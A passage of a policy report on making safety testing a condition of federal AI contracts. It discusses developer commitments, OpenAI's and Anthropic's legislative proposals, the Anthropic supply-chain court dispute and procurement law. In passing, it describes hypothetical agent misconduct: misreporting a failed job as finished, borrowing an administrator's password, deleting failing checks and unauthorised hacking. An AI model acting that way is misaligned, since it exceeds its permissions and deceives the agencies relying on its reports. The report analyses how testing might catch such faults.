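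## What developers have agreed to and what a contract can require

A supplier has to agree to the tests before it signs a contract, no matter who runs them. The large developers have already agreed to quite a lot of testing, though mostly on terms they set themselves. They have been more willing to let outsiders measure what a model can do than how it behaves when a customer uses it.

### Tests and audits already promised

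The firmest existing commitments are the national-security tests that five developers accept under their agreements with CAISI, because the government runs those tests itself.

In September 2026 two of the five went further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator could see what a tester with a copy of the finished model can't, such as a worrying training run or a model that only employees use. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI did this kind of work, but only after the Hugging Face attack.

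However, an evaluator invited by the developer has no obligations to a benefits agency. A contract could entitle the agency to the evaluator's findings on the model it is buying.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, adds outside assessment to developers' commitments. *Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) lists four layers of control that the leaders of six technology companies accepted. The companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the safeguards, and a board committee will receive the reports. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

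The accord concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, much as CAISI does. But Edwards reports that the monitoring should also stop models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways. So six companies have accepted, at least in principle, that somebody should check for unauthorised action. The auditor could do this by reading procedures and logs, without testing how a model responds when a payment job fails. The auditor reports to the company's board, so a federal buyer would need a contract term to see the results.

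No public commitment seems to cover versions that a developer fine-tunes for one agency.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policy papers

Both companies also published proposals for legislation in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models once the center has the expertise and staff. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasts this choice of a civilian tester with the White House's choice of the NSA. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would have developers test their own models and get an independent evaluator to check the results. It also sets out ways for a government agency to stop a dangerous release.

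| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, plus private assessors it certifies | The developer, then an independent evaluator |
| What they test | Capabilities, safeguards and the overall risk of the deployed system | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research |
| When | Before release, and again for later versions above a threshold | Regularly, with a risk report from the developer at least every six months |
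| After a bad result | The developer publishes the finding and its response, and may release the model anyway | An agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or limits on models already in use |
| If the tester lacks time | The developer may release the model | The agency could treat this as a violation |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans would both have someone test for hacking and biological weapons. Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator would also have to consider loss of control, because it is one of the four listed risks. OpenAI asks developers to evaluate misalignment and loss of control themselves, but doesn't say whether CAISI's own test would include them. It is unclear whether tests under either plan would catch a coding agent that deletes failing checks, because both plans concentrate on catastrophes.

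The plans also cover models that a company never releases. OpenAI's proposed pre-release test would not have covered the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI used it only internally. But OpenAI also proposes periodic assessments of "highly capable internal deployments". Anthropic's six-monthly risk report would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones it sells.

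The risk report would also cover every model that Anthropic supplies to outsiders, including Claude Gov. But a system card, the more detailed document that Anthropic wants for individual models, would be required only for models on general release. A version that refuses less, built for intelligence agencies, wouldn't need one.

The papers disagree most about what should happen after a bad result. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows OpenAI's title, Khan (2026) argues that OpenAI's "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advisory. If CAISI warns against a release, the developer can publish the warning and go ahead. It can also go ahead if CAISI is too busy to finish, so the rule is weakest when the most models are waiting. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. She accepts that OpenAI has a legitimate aim, which is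 to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its customers.

Anthropic offers several options for its proposed blocking power, and one is narrow. It would let the agency act only on a listed violation, such as an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on the agency's own view of the risk. A lenient evaluator could therefore leave the agency with no grounds to act. Anthropic anticipates this problem and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

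The disagreement matters much less for a buyer. An agency that sees a bad test result can decline to buy the model without stopping anyone else from using it, and it can wait if the result is late.

OpenAI asks for a purchasing rule of this kind. It wants agencies to keep frontier systems off government devices unless they have had a "recognized safety evaluation", and to buy no products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive work. The evaluation would cover the system as deployed, with its safeguards, rather than the model alone. This is very close to a testing condition, and OpenAI would have to comply with it too. Compliance would be easy for OpenAI, because CAISI already tests its models, and harder for competitors without testing agreements, including Chinese ones. OpenAI doesn't define "recognized", so a private firm's evaluation might be enough.

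### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The government and Anthropic have already disputed a contract term, though it concerned military uses rather than testing. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

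In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on the 26th.

The government's response went far beyond ending a contract. Within a week, Trump and Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these actions in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the government's record "slim". Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

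Anthropic won in California on 27 August. The court found that the first designation was invalid under its statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Anthropic lost in Washington on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the difference from the California ruling to the wording of the two laws. The law at issue in California concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore saw no need for a bad motive and found it enough that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do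 by training it. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

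On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by early December, so the exclusion from defense work still stood.

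### What the dispute means for bargaining over tests

Anthropic showed that a large developer can refuse a contract term and stay in business. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller firm that sold mainly to the government could not have held out.

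The government can threaten a supplier with much more than a lost sale, because the September ruling lets the Defense Department make its contractors remove the supplier's products from their defense work. Winning in court also takes time, and in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The court judged the financial harm to one company "relatively contained" compared with having judges manage the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

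The department might be able to use the same law against a supplier that refused a test. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling may extend to American suppliers whose restrictions on their technology conflict with the government's needs. The argument would be weaker than it was against Anthropic, because refusing a test doesn't restrict what a product can do. But every developer shapes its models by training them, which would give an official some basis for calling an untested model a supply-chain risk.

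This sort of pressure would probably get suppliers to sign, but not to help testers much. Testers need model versions with the safeguards off, complete logs and engineers who answer questions quickly. A supplier that signed under threat could delay all of this and still comply with its contract.

A developer might also fear how the government would use the results. The evidence against Anthropic included a report that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). If refusals can become evidence that a supplier is unreliable, a developer has a reason to keep testers away from its model, or to train out refusals that an agency would want. A testing condition could reduce this fear by limiting how officials may use the results.

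A test might have narrowed the dispute. Officials feared that Claude would stop cooperating in the middle of an operation. Testers could have given Claude Gov several hundred simulated planning tasks and recorded how often it refused and what it refused to do. The D.C. Circuit didn't require such detailed testing and let the secretary make "a clean break" instead. The court also remarked that the department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", and in practice the department would have had to repeat the test with every new version.

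### The required link to economy and efficiency

An agency writing its own contract can generally ask to test what it is buying, as long as the requirement serves its needs. A president who wants a testing condition in every agency's contracts needs broader authority. Without a new statute, the most likely source of that authority is the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. It lets the president set policies he considers necessary to carry out the act, whose stated purpose is an "economical and efficient" system of federal purchasing.

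Courts have long looked for a link between a president's policy and that purpose. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit upheld President Carter's order requiring large contractors to follow wage and price guidelines. The court found a "sufficiently close nexus" with economy and efficiency, as it required, because slower price increases should make the government's purchases cheaper.

President Biden relied on the same act in September 2021, when he ordered agencies to require COVID-19 vaccination of contractors' employees. His administration reasoned that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would finish government work sooner and at lower cost. Three appeals courts concluded that he had probably exceeded his power:

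- The Sixth Circuit, in *Kentucky v. Biden*, read the act as being about how the government runs its own purchasing. A healthier workforce might make a contractor more efficient, but that is something else.
- The Fifth Circuit, in *Louisiana v. Biden*, worried about where the argument would end. A president could equally order contractors' employees to lose weight, since obesity also causes absences.
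- The Eleventh Circuit, in *Georgia v. President of the United States*, accepted that agencies can set standards for the things they buy. It found no power in the act to impose a vaccination rule on contractors' whole workforces.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Mayes v. Biden* and found the link close enough. Biden revoked the mandate a few weeks later, and the court vacated its ruling because there was nothing left to decide. The Supreme Court never settled the question, so a drafter would be wise to write a condition that could survive the stricter readings.

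Testing the version an agency will use is far more closely linked to purchasing than vaccinating the people who built it. If the payment agent borrows an administrator's password or reports a failed job as finished, the government has to pay for repairs and may send money to the wrong people. Finding the fault before the purchase avoids that expense. This should satisfy even the Sixth Circuit, since choosing a product that works is part of purchasing. The same reasoning applies to testing a version fine-tuned for the agency and to retesting for as long as the agency uses the product.

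Weapons tests are harder to justify under the Procurement Act. Whether a payment agent can explain how to make nerve gas has almost no bearing on how well it maintains software. Tests of hacking skill are easier to justify because the agent will work inside a government network. The government could also cite national security, but it might need another statute for that because the Procurement Act's stated purpose is economy and efficiency. The tests that developers accept most readily are therefore not the easiest to justify in a civilian contract.

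The link is weakest for models that the government doesn't buy. A company-wide "greenlight", which Americans for Responsible Innovation may have intended, would cover these models. Much as with the vaccine mandate, the government would be using a contract to change how a company behaves in general.

The Hugging Face attack is the government's best argument for testing every model a supplier has, because a supplier that can't contain its experiments may also put an agency's data at risk. But that risk is a reason to examine the supplier's security, and an agency could ask for evidence of that security without testing every model.

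### Limits on terms for commercial products

The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 further limits contracts for products that the public can also buy. As far as practicable, these contracts should contain only clauses that implement a law or executive order applying to commercial purchases, or that match standard commercial practice. Under procurement rules, officials need a waiver to depart from customary practice. The ordinary versions of Claude and ChatGPT would very likely count as commercial products.

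The government's standard terms for commercial purchases let it inspect or test whatever a supplier offers for acceptance, so an agency can test the payment agent on a few hundred failing jobs without a special clause. The agency can't use those terms to demand access before release, the model's full reasoning or a version without safeguards, because ordinary customers don't get them.

The government might answer that deep testing has become customary, now that the leading developers let CAISI and outside evaluators test their models. That argument is somewhat weak, since developers allow this for governments and researchers rather than for customers. An executive order requiring the tests in commercial purchases would avoid the argument about custom but bring back the question of economy and efficiency, while a statute would settle both.

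The government may have more freedom to set its own contract terms for customised versions of a model. A product can still count as commercial after changes of a kind that other customers could get, or after minor changes for the government. Many businesses fine-tune models, so a version trained on benefits cases might still count as commercial. A model trained on classified data would be much harder to call commercial, so the Defense Department could more easily set its own terms for it.

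GSA's first draft clause illustrates how badly suppliers react to unusual terms. According to the legal blog Subject to Inquiry, it would have given the government a licence for any lawful purpose and stopped a system from refusing a request because of the supplier's own policies. GSA revised the clause twice, and a spokesperson said the changes were partly to "improve commercial workability" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, still thought parts of the final clause could discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

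### Industry's objections

Delay is the most predictable complaint about testing. If a developer replaces its model every three months and each test takes 30 days, agencies will be without the newest version about a third of the time. During that time, staff at a benefits agency would be using older software than the public.

Most of this delay is avoidable if the condition applies only to the version sold to the agency. The developer can release its model to everyone else on schedule, and CAISI can start testing before the release, as it does now. Until testing is finished, the agency can keep using the last tested version or accept an urgently needed model with limited permissions. A condition that delayed public release would be far harder to defend.

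Trade secrets are a more serious worry. A tester who sees unreleased models and their full reasoning could learn things that a competitor would pay a lot for. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, but an official who changes jobs still has the knowledge. Khan considers it close to unavoidable that staff will move back and forth between CAISI and the developers, since few other people have the expertise, and calls for recusal rules and cooling-off periods.

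The choice of test can also limit how much confidential information a developer exposes. Testers who watch the finished payment agent work see little that a paying customer couldn't, unlike testers who probe a model's internals. A contract could give testers only the access each test needs and let them do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises. Anthropic proposes that evaluators not copy, keep or disclose confidential information but remain generally free to publish their concerns. A developer that accepts these terms for a private evaluator would have trouble explaining why CAISI can't work under similar ones.

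Resellers have the strongest objection, because they don't control the model. Subject to Inquiry reports that GSA's first draft made the main contractor responsible for any AI provider whose system it used, even one that was not a party to the contract. If CAISI asked for a version of the model without safeguards, the reseller could only pass the request on to the developer. A small reseller has little chance of persuading a company the size of OpenAI to agree.

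A drafter could address this by dividing the duty. The developer would submit the model to CAISI once, and every reseller could rely on the result. Each reseller would be responsible only for what it had added, such as the system prompt, the tools and the connection to the agency's database. If the developer refused, the reseller would have to build on another model. This would burden the reseller, but it is the firm that can most easily switch, and the risk of losing its business gives the developer a reason to cooperate. For an open-weight model, CAISI can download the weights without asking anyone.

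### The case for voluntary testing

The Foundation for American Innovation proposed a voluntary scheme in May 2026. Developers could let CAISI try out models that had materially new capabilities. The head of CISA would then fund help for federal, state and local bodies and private organisations to strengthen their defences in time. Developers would take part to avoid a public backlash for knowingly releasing something that threatened critical systems, and perhaps to head off stricter rules.

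The scheme has advantages over a contract condition. It could start under existing law, which matters when a new model is weeks away. It would also help towns and companies that will never buy a frontier model but may face attackers who use one. Developers have been fairly open with CAISI so far, perhaps partly because no federal sale depends on the result.

The main weakness of a voluntary agreement is that the developer can end the government's access whenever it likes. It would be most tempted to do this just before a rushed launch or after an embarrassing result, when the government would most want to test the model. Fear of a backlash deters the developer only if the public would find out, which is less likely now that CAISI has stopped publishing. The threat of stricter rules also weakens each year that Congress fails to pass any.

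An agency learns little about the product it uses from a voluntary testing scheme meant to warn the country about dangerous capabilities. Developers have no particular reason to offer CAISI an agency's payment agent, for example, with the tools and permissions it has in actual use, unless a contract gives them one.

A testing condition in a contract secures no access to a model if the supplier walks away from the contract, as Anthropic did. CAISI's voluntary agreements don't depend on a sale, so replacing them with a purchasing rule would be a mistake. The condition could instead accept a recent CAISI result for the same version of the model and require a new test only when there isn't one.
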